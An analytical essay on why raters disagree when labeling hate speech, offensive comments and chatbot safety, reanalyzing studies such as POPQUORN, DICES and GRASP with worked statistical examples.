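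The definition of hate speech probably contributed to this. It covered both hostility based on identity and false statements that damage a person's reputation, so a rater could apply it to an untrue accusation against Donald Trump or Kamala Harris that had nothing to do with race, religion or gender. Sap and colleagues asked about racism, so the two results concern different judgments as well as different posts.

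The sample is also very small for a study of politics. Only six of the 34 raters called themselves conservative or very conservative, and only three were Republicans. The statistical test used about 3,000 judgments, but many came from the same people. One or two conservatives with an unusually broad idea of hate speech could have produced much of the difference.

### The Speculation label

In the election study, Speculation was the label most closely tied to raters' ideology. The instructions defined it as unverified claims spread for political advantage, and centrists and independents used it most. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association, was 0.27. Raters' ideology therefore accounted for about 7% (0.27 squared) of the variation in whether they applied the label.

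Wang and colleagues describe agreement on Speculation as relatively high. If so, the label would be a striking example of people agreeing on a judgment that depends on their politics. But the agreement scores do not support that description:

| Label | Percent agreement, raters | Kappa, raters | Kappa, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 83% | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Hate speech | 91% | 0.32 | 0.62 |
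| Sensationalism | 68% | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Speculation | 68% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Satire | 92% | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Speculation had the lowest percent agreement of the five labels, just below Sensationalism, and the second-lowest kappa. Its alpha was only 0.15. The six language models that labeled the same kinds of post agreed with one another much more, but their agreement on Speculation was also the second-lowest of the five labels.

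The study also reports an average alpha of 0.62 for its human raters, but this doesn't represent typical agreement because it uses only the best-scoring set of raters for each label. The researchers calculated agreement separately for small batches of 25 posts, each with three raters, so the scores varied widely, and picking the best one favors batches that scored high by chance. Kappa for Speculation, for example, ranged from −0.08 in one batch to 0.57 in another.

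We would expect low agreement if people with different politics used the label differently, but 7% of the variation is too little to explain most of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues didn't compare groups of three raters who shared an ideology with groups who didn't, so the study doesn't show whether a pool of only centrists would have agreed more.

### Attitudes behind the party label

Party is a rough guide to what people think about a particular post. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, racist beliefs predicted ratings of anti-Black posts better than politics did, although the two were closely related, with a correlation of 0.703. The published correlations allow a rough estimate of how much politics matters among people with the same level of racist beliefs:

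(−0.441 − (−0.574 × 0.703)) / √((1 − 0.574²) × (1 − 0.703²)) = −0.06

Controlling for raters' racist beliefs weakens the correlation between conservatism and racism ratings from −0.44 to −0.06. Controlling for conservatism weakens the correlation between racist beliefs and those ratings only from −0.57 to −0.41. A liberal and a conservative with similar beliefs about race would therefore probably rate these posts more alike than two conservatives with very different beliefs would.

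A person's political surroundings may still shape those beliefs. The questions about race also overlap with the posts. Someone who agrees that minorities are "getting too demanding" is likely to see nothing wrong with asking for a white history month, so the two answers partly measure the same opinion. That overlap is useful for the argument about pools of similar raters because it identifies a specific shared prior.

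Views on free speech may also shift judgments. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed people in ten countries the same hateful post and found that both ideology and free-speech values predicted what participants wanted platforms to do about it.

Solomon and colleagues interpret Republicans' reluctance to remove posts as a fairly consistent commitment to free speech. The ratings collected by Sap and colleagues fit this interpretation less well. People who strongly supported the freedom to use offensive speech gave lower racism ratings to anti-Black posts, but in the second study they gave higher ones to posts in African American English. A general tolerance of offensive speech should not make harmless posts seem more racist. But a person could call these posts racist and still not want them removed.

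## How race, gender and age shift judgments, and how much group traits explain

Race, gender and age are easier to record than beliefs, and recruitment platforms can balance a pool of raters by them. If people who share these traits also share ideas about what is offensive, a short survey would be enough to tell how alike a project's raters are. Several studies have found differences between racial and age groups, but some of these differences are much less certain than they first appeared, and knowing a rater's traits barely helps to predict their labels.

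### Race and age in a US sample

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset whose raters matched the US population by sex, age and race. For its offensiveness task, 262 people recruited through Prolific each rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The 1,500 comments received an average of 8.7 ratings each. Pei and Jurgens expected background to matter most for borderline comments, so they favored those in the sample. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.29.

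They then fitted this model:

rating = overall average + gender + race + age + education + comment's own level + noise

Compared with Asian raters, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher and White raters scored them 0.10 points lower, a gap of about 0.29 points between Black and White raters. People aged 60 to 64 scored comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did, and people over 65 scored them 0.12 points higher. Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people may be less used to how people write on Reddit. Men's and women's scores didn't differ significantly.

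Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the scores the comments had received in an earlier dataset. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, and they infer that the earlier raters were probably White.

There is a simpler explanation. Most raters in a sample that matches the US population are White, so a typical comment might have six ratings from White raters and one from a Black rater. If we treat the alpha of 0.29 as the reliability of one rating, an average of six has a reliability of about 0.71. Noise alone would then lower the correlation to

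0.66 × √(0.29 / 0.71) = 0.42

even if Black and White raters had exactly the same views.

### Race and gender in combination

Most datasets have too few ratings per item to compare small groups. DICES-350, described in *DICES Dataset* (2023), is an exception because all 123 raters judged all 350 chatbot conversations. Removing 19 unreliable raters left 104 judgments per conversation. The raters all lived in the United States, and *DICES Dataset* describes them as balanced across gender, ethnicity and age group.

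In the conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply on 16 aspects of safety, such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed these ratings together with those from DICES-990. The combined data covered 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India. They counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater answered "unsafe" to any of the questions.

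This rule can magnify small differences between raters. Suppose one rater has a 3% chance of answering "unsafe" to each of 16 questions and another has a 5% chance. If the answers were independent, the first would call 39% of conversations unsafe overall and the second 56%.

In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait for their return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence made Black raters more sensitive to the subject.

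They chose this conversation as an illustration, and the gap isn't typical. Across the whole dataset, race made no clear difference on its own once their model accounted for raters' other traits. Men and women probably differed somewhat, but the estimate was too uncertain to call the difference large.

Combinations of race and gender had stronger effects. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to do so. Women were stricter than men among South Asian raters but more lenient among East Asian raters. Averaging over all women partly cancels these differences, so a study that tested gender alone could miss them.

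However, only 24 raters were East Asian, counting both men and women, and only 10 were Indigenous. Homan and colleagues call it "staggering" that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content. But the 95% interval for that figure runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

Researchers who test many combinations will find some striking ones by chance. Homan and colleagues used a multilevel model, which pulls extreme estimates for small groups toward the average. *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* warns that this protection depends on assumptions that real data are likely to break, though some researchers believe it solves the problem.

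The combinations also did little to improve the model's fit. Raters' traits and the phase of data collection together accounted for 28% of the variation in ratings without the combinations and 30% with them. Both versions accounted for 60% once the model also allowed for differences between individual raters and conversations.

Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age, but they contradict themselves about its direction. In one passage they associate each older generation with 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but in their discussion they say that younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe". Their result therefore neither supports nor undermines the POPQUORN finding that older people gave higher ratings.

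### Fifty ratings from one person

Each person rates many comments, and some people are stricter than others, so we learn little more about a group by collecting extra ratings from the same member. Similarly, if we measured one Dutch person's height fifty times, we would know that person's height very well, but not much more about how tall Dutch people are.

Like Saakyan and colleagues, Homan and colleagues included a baseline for each rater, a term in the model for that rater's own strictness. Pei and Jurgens included baselines only for the comments. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalyzed POPQUORN and three other datasets with baselines for both raters and comments. They found that none of the raters' traits had a detectable effect by itself in POPQUORN.

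They also refitted Pei and Jurgens' original model with and without a rater baseline. The table shows each group's difference from Asian raters. The standard error, in parentheses, is roughly how much an estimate would vary if the study were repeated with new raters. An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

| Group | Without rater baseline | With rater baseline |
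|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.183 (0.045) | 0.187 (0.160) |
| White | −0.105 (0.038) | −0.099 (0.135) |
| Hispanic | −0.406 (0.078) | −0.397 (0.279) |

The estimated differences hardly change, but the standard errors become about 3.6 times as large. None of the three differences is then statistically significant. This is how the omission makes group effects look more certain than they are:

1. A rater who is half a point stricter than average tends to rate all 50 comments half a point higher.
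2. Without a rater baseline, the model treats those 50 ratings as 50 separate pieces of evidence about the rater's group.
3. Random slips mostly cancel out over 50 ratings, but strictness doesn't, because it pushes every rating in the same direction.
4. If a small group happens to include a few strict people, the model attributes their strictness to the group and gives the result too small a standard error.

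A short calculation reproduces the increase in the table. Suppose the variance that remains after accounting for the comments is 1, of which 0.24 comes from raters' general strictness and 0.76 from everything else. The average of one person's 50 ratings then has a variance of

0.24 + 0.76/50 = 0.255

In a model without the baseline, all the variance shrinks with the number of ratings, which gives a variance of 1/50, or 0.02. The correct standard error is about 3.6 times as large (√(0.255/0.02)). For comparing groups, 50 ratings from one person provide only about as much information as four ratings from different people.

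Having each person rate more comments would hardly make the comparison more precise. With 500 comments each, the variance would fall only from 0.255 to 0.242. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many raters, or roughly 1,050 instead of 262.

With the baseline included, Black raters could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 points more lenient than Asian raters to 0.50 points stricter, so the reanalysis doesn't show that racial groups agree about offensiveness.

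Asian raters were also a small group, so every comparison with them is imprecise. The gap between Black and White raters was 0.29 points. If about 70% of the raters were White, the published standard errors imply a standard error of roughly 0.10 for that gap, even with a rater baseline, so the gap is unlikely to be pure chance.

Maurer and colleagues' main analysis compared Black and White raters directly and found no clear effect. But it estimated 455 effects at once, using a method that pushes small and uncertain ones toward zero, so it could easily have missed a real difference of this size. POPQUORN therefore still provides some evidence that Black raters were stricter than White raters. It provides weaker evidence that people over 60 were stricter, because each age group was small.

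The same problem may affect *PluriHarms* (2026), which collected ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ten of 13 rater traits significantly predicted the ratings, but the model included a separate baseline only for each prompt, not for each rater.

According to Maurer and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues' model of toxic comments also had no rater baseline. But its finding that religious raters are stricter probably holds. More than 10,000 people called religion either "very important" or "not important", and the difference between these two groups would be clear even if the standard error were several times as large.

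### Effects that depend on the comment

The other datasets in the reanalysis were D3CODE, the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, and parts of Kumar and colleagues' survey. No rater trait had a clear effect by itself in the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, but concern for Care did in D3CODE, as Davani and colleagues had also found.

Some traits mattered only for certain comments, producing group-by-item differences. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In D3CODE, women tended to give higher ratings to comments containing prostitution-related slurs.

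However, such effects may not carry over to a new pool of raters. Maurer and colleagues randomly split D3CODE's raters in half, with similar demographics in each group, and analyzed each group separately. Both groups had rated the same comments, but only about half of the effects that were clear in one group were also clear in the other.

Hindu raters in the hate-speech collection happened to rate more comments with many misspellings and slang words than other raters did. They seemed to judge these comments more leniently, but the effect turned out to come from this imbalance, so it is little evidence about Hindu raters in general.

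In Kumar and colleagues' survey, the clearest predictors of whether people rated a comment toxic were whether they were fine with seeing it and whether they wanted it removed. This is expected, since wanting a comment removed is close to calling it toxic. Including these answers as predictors could also hide the effect of religion, if religious people are stricter because they find more comments unacceptable.

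### Predicting one person's label

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. In POPQUORN, Black raters' average was 0.29 points higher than White raters', but the published standard errors imply that ratings of the same comment had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. With that much variation, a randomly chosen Black rater would rate a comment higher than a randomly chosen White rater about 57% of the time, ignoring ties.

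*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters' traits help to predict their individual labels, using 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' survey. In the basic model, a shared language model processed each comment, and a separate final layer for each rater was trained to predict that person's labels.

They then added a layer for each group, such as one shared by all women, and trained separate versions of the model for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly shuffled raters between groups, keeping group sizes the same. If traits carried useful information, the real groups should have produced better predictions than the shuffled ones.

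For every trait, the differences between predictions made without groups, with real groups and with shuffled groups were not statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels, predictions for women scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. The scores for men were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

But the model had already learned from each person's own ratings. A person's gender may help predict her labels when we know nothing else about her, even if it adds nothing once we have seen how she labels 20 comments. The experiment also left out race, religion and politics.

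Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed the first of these problems in *Beyond Demographics* by also testing predictions for new raters. They combined five datasets, including the offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN and the safety ratings from DICES-350, and trained a language model to predict a particular person's rating. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

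When the model had other ratings by the same people, their traits improved its predictions, but each rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding traits to the ID number brought no substantial further gain. For new raters, traits made almost no difference.

To find out why traits helped only with familiar raters, the researchers looked at people with unusual profiles. A profile such as "Hispanic woman, aged 40 to 44, with a college degree" might fit only one person in the data, so the model could use it to identify her. Most of the improvement came from people with unique profiles, and the researchers found no consistent improvement for people who shared a profile with many others.

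This is good evidence that race, gender, age and education reveal little about how a particular stranger will label a text. It doesn't rule out differences between group averages, because the score depends on predicting the exact answer, and an average shift of 0.3 points on a five-point scale will rarely change which answer is most likely. Some datasets also had few raters for the model to learn from, with only 104 in DICES-350.

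### How a small shift can decide a close vote

Other studies also find that traits explain little. In Saakyan and colleagues' eight safety datasets, adding demographics to the model reduced unexplained variance between raters by about 5% on average. In *PluriHarms*, rater traits accounted for 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. That dataset was designed so that most of the variation was between prompts, which limited how much any rater trait could explain.

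It would be wrong to conclude from this that group traits can't affect labels, because a majority vote can widen a small gap, as in the earlier example of religious and non-religious raters. Suppose each rater in one group has a 0.45 chance of calling a comment harmful, and each rater in another has a 0.55 chance. If five people vote independently, the chance that at least three say "harmful" is

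10 × 0.45³ × 0.55² + 5 × 0.45⁴ × 0.55 + 0.45⁵ = 0.41

for the first group and 0.59 for the second. A difference of 10 percentage points between individuals becomes a difference of about 19 points between majorities. With 25 raters, the figures are 31% and 69%.

A trait can explain very little of the variation in moral labels even when two groups' averages differ by 0.1. If each group contains half the raters and the overall average is 0.5, each group's average is 0.05 away from it. The variance between groups is then 0.05², or 0.0025, while the total variance of the yes-or-no labels is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Group membership therefore explains 1% of the variation.

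The 5% from Saakyan and colleagues' study is close to this, because it is a share of only the variation between raters. If raters' general strictness makes up about a quarter of the variation in ratings of the same item, as the POPQUORN figures imply, then 5% of that quarter is a little over 1% of the variation.

On clear items, the same shift matters much less. If it raises each rater's chance of saying "harmful" from 0.10 to 0.20, the chance of a harmful majority rises only from 1% to 6%. The effect on a dataset therefore depends on how many close items it contains.

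The calculation also assumes that the groups really differ, but POPQUORN has too few raters to establish this for most traits. Group traits also leave about 95% of the variation between raters unexplained, so five people can reach a different majority from five others of the same race, gender and age because one set happens to be stricter.

### Disagreement over reclaimed slurs

We might expect raters with a shared identity to agree most about slurs aimed at their own community. Members sometimes reclaim these slurs, using them among themselves to express friendship or pride. Outsiders may mistake this for abuse, so moderation projects often look for raters from that community.

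Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 members of three communities to label social media posts containing slurs. Black raters judged posts with the n-word, LGBTQIA+ raters judged posts with an anti-gay slur, and women judged posts with the b-word. Each rater labeled the 100 posts for one slur.

Raters in the same community often disagreed. The average alpha across all questions was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for the b-word. The highest alpha for a single question was 0.33, for whether the b-word was derogatory.

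Raters also decided whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, once assuming the author was a fellow member of the community and once assuming the author was an outsider. For fellow members, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs. For outsiders, it was 0.24 for the anti-gay slur and 0.25 for the b-word, but −0.06 for the n-word. The negative score may exaggerate the disagreement, because alpha can be close to zero even when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

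Raters sometimes disagreed because they knew different things. One post used the b-word in a joke about people wanting "a lemonade moment". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*. Another thought it was nonsense, and the two gave the post opposite labels. Chance and colleagues also interviewed seven of the raters and found that upbringing and personal experience shaped how people felt about the words.

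The study is too small to show how much these communities disagree in general. Chance and colleagues recruited through groups for Black, queer and women AI researchers, and they say the results don't generalize. Raters received no training and no information about the posts' authors or audience, and both gaps probably lowered agreement. No outsiders labeled the same posts, so the study can't show whether members agreed with one another more than outsiders would have.

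Even so, the results count against the idea that people who share an identity reliably share priors. These raters belonged to the same community, and many probably had similar jobs and education, but they disagreed about when a slur was acceptable. A project therefore can't assume that its raters will agree on this just because they are all Black or all women. If it hires three Black raters and follows their majority on the n-word, the label may depend largely on which three it hired.

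## Measuring agreement within and between groups

An alpha calculated within one group can't show whether the group has a view of its own. If Black raters reach an alpha of 0.4 on a set of posts, they might agree just as much with White raters. The agreement would then come from the posts rather than from anything the group shares. Researchers can distinguish these two sources of agreement only if several groups label the same posts.

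The GRASP method, which Prabhakaran and colleagues developed for this purpose, has four steps:

1. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha among the members of a group.
2. Calculate how well members agree with everyone outside the group.
3. Divide the in-group figure by the cross-group figure.
4. Shuffle the raters' backgrounds to see how often a random group gives an equally extreme result.

### Agreement between two groups

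The cross-group figure is cross-replication reliability, a measure from Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*. It works like alpha, except that every pair of labels contains one from each group:

cross-replication reliability = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In this invented example, two raters from each group label four comments:

| Comment | Group A | Group B |
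|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful, harmful | harmful, harmful |
| 2 | harmful, harmful | not harmful, not harmful |
| 3 | not harmful, not harmful | not harmful, not harmful |
| 4 | not harmful, not harmful | not harmful, not harmful |

Alpha is 1 in both groups. Each comment has four cross-group pairs, and only those for comment 2 differ, so observed disagreement is 4/16, or 0.25. Group A uses "harmful" for half of its labels and Group B for a quarter, so two labels drawn at random, one from each group, differ with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. Cross-replication reliability is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

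Wong and colleagues collected 4 million judgments of facial expressions. For "contentment", raters in each of two cities agreed well with one another but not with raters in the other city.

Cross-replication reliability calculates expected disagreement from each group's own label frequencies. If one group is stricter, some of the resulting mismatches count as expected, so the measure partly discounts the difference in severity, much as Cohen's kappa does for two raters.

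Prabhakaran and colleagues call the ratio of the two figures the group association index. In the invented example it is 1/0.5, or 2. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. A ratio of 1 means that they agree equally with both, whether agreement is high (0.8/0.8) or low (0.1/0.1). A ratio below 1 means that they agree more with outsiders, which could happen if the group combines people with very different views.

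The ratio can be high because the group is unusually united or because it is unusually far from everyone else. A noise-corrected version helps to separate these:

corrected reliability = cross-replication reliability / √(alpha in group A × alpha in group B)

According to Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023), this measure can often be read as the correlation between the two groups' combined ratings. A value near 1 means the groups rank the items in much the same order, even if individual raters are inconsistent.

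### The shuffling test

A small group can have an extreme ratio by chance. To check for this, Prabhakaran and colleagues keep each rater's answers but randomly reassign the demographic profiles, so the nine "White men" in a shuffled dataset are nine random raters. They repeat the shuffle many times, recalculating the figures each time, and count how often a random group gives a more extreme result than the real one.

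Each person's answers stay together, so a very strict rater still counts as one person, unlike in the original POPQUORN analysis.

The published test counts only the shuffles above a high result or below a low one, so a group with nothing unusual about it has a 10% chance of passing the 0.05 threshold, rather than 5%. Prabhakaran and colleagues also mark the results that remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among results called significant.

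### Results for chatbot safety

In DICES-350, where every rater judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, neither age nor gender mattered by itself. The ratios for those groups ran from 0.92 to 1.07. Among the racial groups, only Latine raters had a significant ratio (1.14). Combinations of race and gender produced larger differences:

| Group | Raters | In-group alpha | Cross-replication reliability | Ratio |
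|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested 20 groups, so we would expect about two significant ratios by chance. They found six, but only the ratio for White men remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

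They suggest that groups with low ratios, such as Asian women, contain subgroups that agree more with outsiders. That may be true, but Asian women needn't have had an unusual view as a group. In-group alpha was between 0.16 and 0.19 for all the age and gender groups, so 0.17 is a reasonable estimate for everyone else. The corrected reliability for Asian women is then 0.134/√(0.073 × 0.17), or 1.2. This estimate is imprecise, since a true correlation can't exceed 1, but Asian women mainly disagreed with one another, and there is no evidence here that their average ranking of the conversations was different.

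A broad group can also contain subgroups that are more united than the whole. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) applied the index to safety ratings of AI-generated images in the DIVE dataset. The ratio was 1.03 for all Gen Z raters, but 1.38 for Black, 1.19 for White and 1.12 for Latine Gen Z raters. The study attributes a high ratio among Black raters to low in-group agreement and high cross-replication reliability, but that combination would give a ratio below 1.

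A few raters can greatly change the ratio for a small group. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) applied the same measures to toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues' survey, then removed 17 raters who agreed least with others, 12 of them Republicans. This raised the ratio for Republican men from 0.70 to 1.36, so a group that had seemed divided now seemed united.

### Results for offensive comments

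For D3CODE, Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or more out of 5 as "offensive". Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, from 1.15 in Oceania and Latin America to 1.36 in Sub-Saharan Africa. But the highest in-group alpha was only 0.143, in North America. People agreed somewhat more with others from their own region than with outsiders, but agreement was low in both cases.

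The highest ratio, 2.2, came from raters over 50 in the Sinosphere. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe this group as having high in-group agreement, but its alpha of 0.137 did not differ significantly from that of random groups. The ratio is high mainly because cross-replication reliability was only 0.061.

This looks like a real difference between the comments that older raters in the Sinosphere found offensive and those that other people did. If everyone else's alpha is about 0.107, close to the figures for men and women in the dataset, the corrected reliability is 0.061/√(0.137 × 0.107), or 0.50, so the two groups would rank the comments quite differently. Differences in values could explain part of this, and so could how well the older raters understood the English comments.

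The estimate also rests on few comparisons. The dataset had 104 of these raters and about 130 separate sets of 35 comments. If people received sets at random, only about 40 pairs of these raters would have judged the same comments. The 41 people who identified as neither men nor women, whose ratio was 2.17, would have formed only about six such pairs.

Prabhakaran and colleagues compare traits such as age and region by the highest ratio found in any of each trait's groups, and use this as a guide to which traits matter most when recruiting raters. This method favors traits that divide raters into many small groups, because small groups produce more extreme ratios by chance.

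### Why White men agreed more

Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the high agreement among White men to their preference for "safe". These men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the whole dataset.

A shared tendency to choose one label raises percent agreement. If nine men each called a random quarter of the conversations unsafe, any two of them would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the conversations. If they instead chose one label at random twice as often as the other, they would agree on 55.6%. But alpha subtracts this chance agreement, so it would be about zero in both cases, and the shared tendency can't by itself explain an alpha of 0.218.

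The leaning better explains another GRASP measure, plurality size, which is the average share of a group that gives the group's most popular answer, with no correction for chance. White men had the highest value of any group, 0.835. A figure caption in the GRASP paper states that they agreed less than other groups on this measure, but the table shows the opposite. On measures that don't correct for chance, part of their apparent unity is therefore an effect of the statistic.

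The rest of the evidence mainly suggests a difference in severity. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each group's most popular answers with those of everyone else. Agreement was 0.45 between White men and everyone else, compared with 0.80 between men and women. We would expect this if White men needed stronger evidence before calling a conversation unsafe, because their majority would often differ from other people's on borderline conversations. Yet their corrected reliability is about 0.173/√(0.218 × 0.17), or 0.90. They seem to have ranked the conversations much as other raters did but used a different threshold for calling them unsafe.

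A severity difference between groups doesn't explain why White men had a higher alpha, but unusually similar strictness among them might. Suppose half of a group calls 10% of conversations unsafe and the other half calls 60% unsafe. The two halves will disagree on at least half of the conversations, even if everyone ranks them in the same order. Nine men with roughly the same threshold would avoid this. Luck may also have contributed, since their alpha, unlike their ratio, was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

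A group can rate more or less severely than others because its members share an assumption. If these men assumed that a chatbot's rude replies rarely hurt anyone, they would have chosen "safe" more often on all kinds of conversations. We can't tell from their ratings whether they believed this, or whether their threshold for "unsafe" was closer to the intended one than everyone else's.

### Multilevel models and the single-culture check

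Multilevel models compare groups' average ratings rather than their agreement, so they can detect when one group rates more severely than another, a difference that cross-replication reliability only partly reflects. But none of the models that Homan and colleagues fitted to the DICES data allowed the effect of race to vary freely between conversations, so opposite effects on different conversations could cancel out.

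Some of the models partly addressed this by letting the effect of race depend on how harmful an expert considered the conversation. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters, the difference was only 11 percentage points. However, the data included just ten Indigenous raters. This approach also detects only differences that follow the expert's scale of harm, so it would miss a group that was unusually strict about religion and unusually lenient about politics.

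A model could include a separate effect for each group on each conversation, but estimating those effects would require several raters from every group for every conversation. Most datasets don't have that many, though DICES-350 does for broad groups.

Both GRASP and multilevel models require researchers to choose the groups in advance. If religion divides the raters and nobody recorded it, neither method can test for it directly. The single-culture check in cultural consensus theory can find two groups without any information about who belongs to them, because it looks for patterns in the agreement between individuals.

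But the check can miss a small minority. Suppose 100 people complete a long questionnaire, and chance-corrected agreement is 0.6 between people with the same view and 0.2 between people with different views. If 50 people hold each view, the strongest pattern in the answers is only twice as strong as the next, and the group fails the check, which usually requires a ratio of at least 3. If 90 people hold one view and 10 hold the other, the ratio is about 10 and the group passes. Researchers could then treat the ten as poor raters, even though they agree with one another as much as the majority do.

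### Predicting another group's answers

Researchers can also ask raters to predict how another group would answer, then compare the predictions with that group's actual answers. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) did this in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, using 2,310 YouTube comments on US political news videos. They aimed to have at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents rate each comment. Raters judged how offensive they found the comment and how offensive members of the other two groups would find it.

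Democrats and independents agreed more about what would offend Republicans than any other two groups did about the third. But their predictions matched Republicans' own ratings poorly. Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that a pool of only Democrats and independents could give consistent answers about Republicans that don't reflect what Republicans think.

This test is unusually direct because the label should record what offends Republicans, and Republicans reported this themselves. It also shows that even agreement between two groups can come from a shared assumption, in this case about a third group.

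The predictions may have been better than the poor match suggests, because Republicans also disagreed with one another. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* reanalyzed these ratings after removing 25 raters who agreed little with others. Alpha was 0.230 among Democrats predicting Republicans' answers and 0.167 among Republicans rating for themselves, while cross-replication reliability between the two was 0.166. The corrected figure is

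0.166 / √(0.230 × 0.167) = 0.85

The same calculation gives 1.0 for independents' predictions. Both groups therefore seem to have had a fairly good idea of which comments Republicans would find more offensive. They could still have misjudged how easily Republicans take offense overall, since cross-replication reliability doesn't fully penalize that error. The result is weaker evidence of a shared misconception than Weerasooriya and colleagues suggest.

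Asking raters to predict another group's ratings can show whether the raters know that the other group sees a comment differently. But checking these predictions requires recruiting the other group, which also lets a project compare the two groups' own ratings.

### Asking raters what influenced them

Researchers can also ask people directly which parts of their background affected a judgment. Arzberger and colleagues did this with 30 online workers, using a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a beauty product. Participants highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, attached labels such as "gender", "class" or "native language", and explained how these parts of their background had shaped their view. They could also add their own labels.

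Participants' explanations of their judgments can reveal influences that a demographic survey would miss. One participant connected her view of disability to her experience of psychological problems. Another first rated a job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who were completely fluent.

The labels weren't always reliable. One woman wrote that people on lower incomes might feel excluded by a luxury product, but labelled this "gender" although "class" was available. Other participants gave very short answers, and one wrote only "Women". The study design may also have encouraged people to mention gender, because participants reported their gender, ethnicity and ability at the start and then read texts designed to raise the issue of gender discrimination. Participants took an average of 32 minutes, so it would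 hardly be practical to collect this much detail on thousands of items.

A more basic problem is that people may not report an assumption that seems obvious to them. One participant highlighted the job advertisement's reference to women's input but didn't write that she approved of it. She later explained that anyone could see it was a good thing. If an assumption seems obvious to everyone in a pool of raters, nobody may think to mention it.

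### Assumptions that everyone shares

The statistical tests have a similar limit, as the earlier model of a rating shows. In its main example, the intended value (variance 0.4) and the group's reading of the items (variance 0.3) gave an in-group reliability of 0.70. If outsiders have an unrelated reading with the same variance, they share only the intended value with the group, so cross-group reliability is 0.40 and the ratio of in-group to cross-group reliability is 1.75.

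If outsiders share the group's reading, cross-group reliability is also 0.70, and the ratio of within-group to cross-group reliability falls to 1. The result would be the same if nobody had a shared prior and the intended value had a variance of 0.7. A multilevel model would include the common assumption in each item's own level, and the single-culture check would indicate one culture. People would also predict one another's answers correctly.

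Unofficial Google Data Science suggests comparing ordinary raters with experts, so that cross-replication reliability measures validity. This works only if the experts are a good guide to the intended value. Unofficial Google Data Science compares agreement between groups to measuring the speed of light both from the motion of Jupiter's moon Io and with lasers. Those two methods have very different sources of error, so their agreement is strong evidence. Experts and ordinary raters who grew up in the same country may have much more in common, so their agreement may be weaker evidence.

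All the raters in DICES-350 lived in the United States, so an assumption common to Americans would not show up as a difference between its groups. D3CODE, with raters from 21 countries, could reveal such an assumption, but not one shared by people in all those countries who read English well and take part in online studies.

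## What a mixed pool does to reliability statistics

An agreement score for a mixed pool averages over pairs of raters from the same group and pairs from different groups. The score therefore changes with the mix of people, even if nobody labels any item differently. Mixing groups usually lowers alpha but sometimes raises it, and the change is a poor guide to whether the labels have become more valid.

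Three invented examples show why. They all assume large pools, so that luck in who gets hired doesn't affect the figures.

### Contested items lower alpha

Suppose two groups of raters label 100 comments as harmful or harmless. They agree on 80. The other 20 are contested, with one group mostly labeling them one way and the other group mostly labeling them the other.

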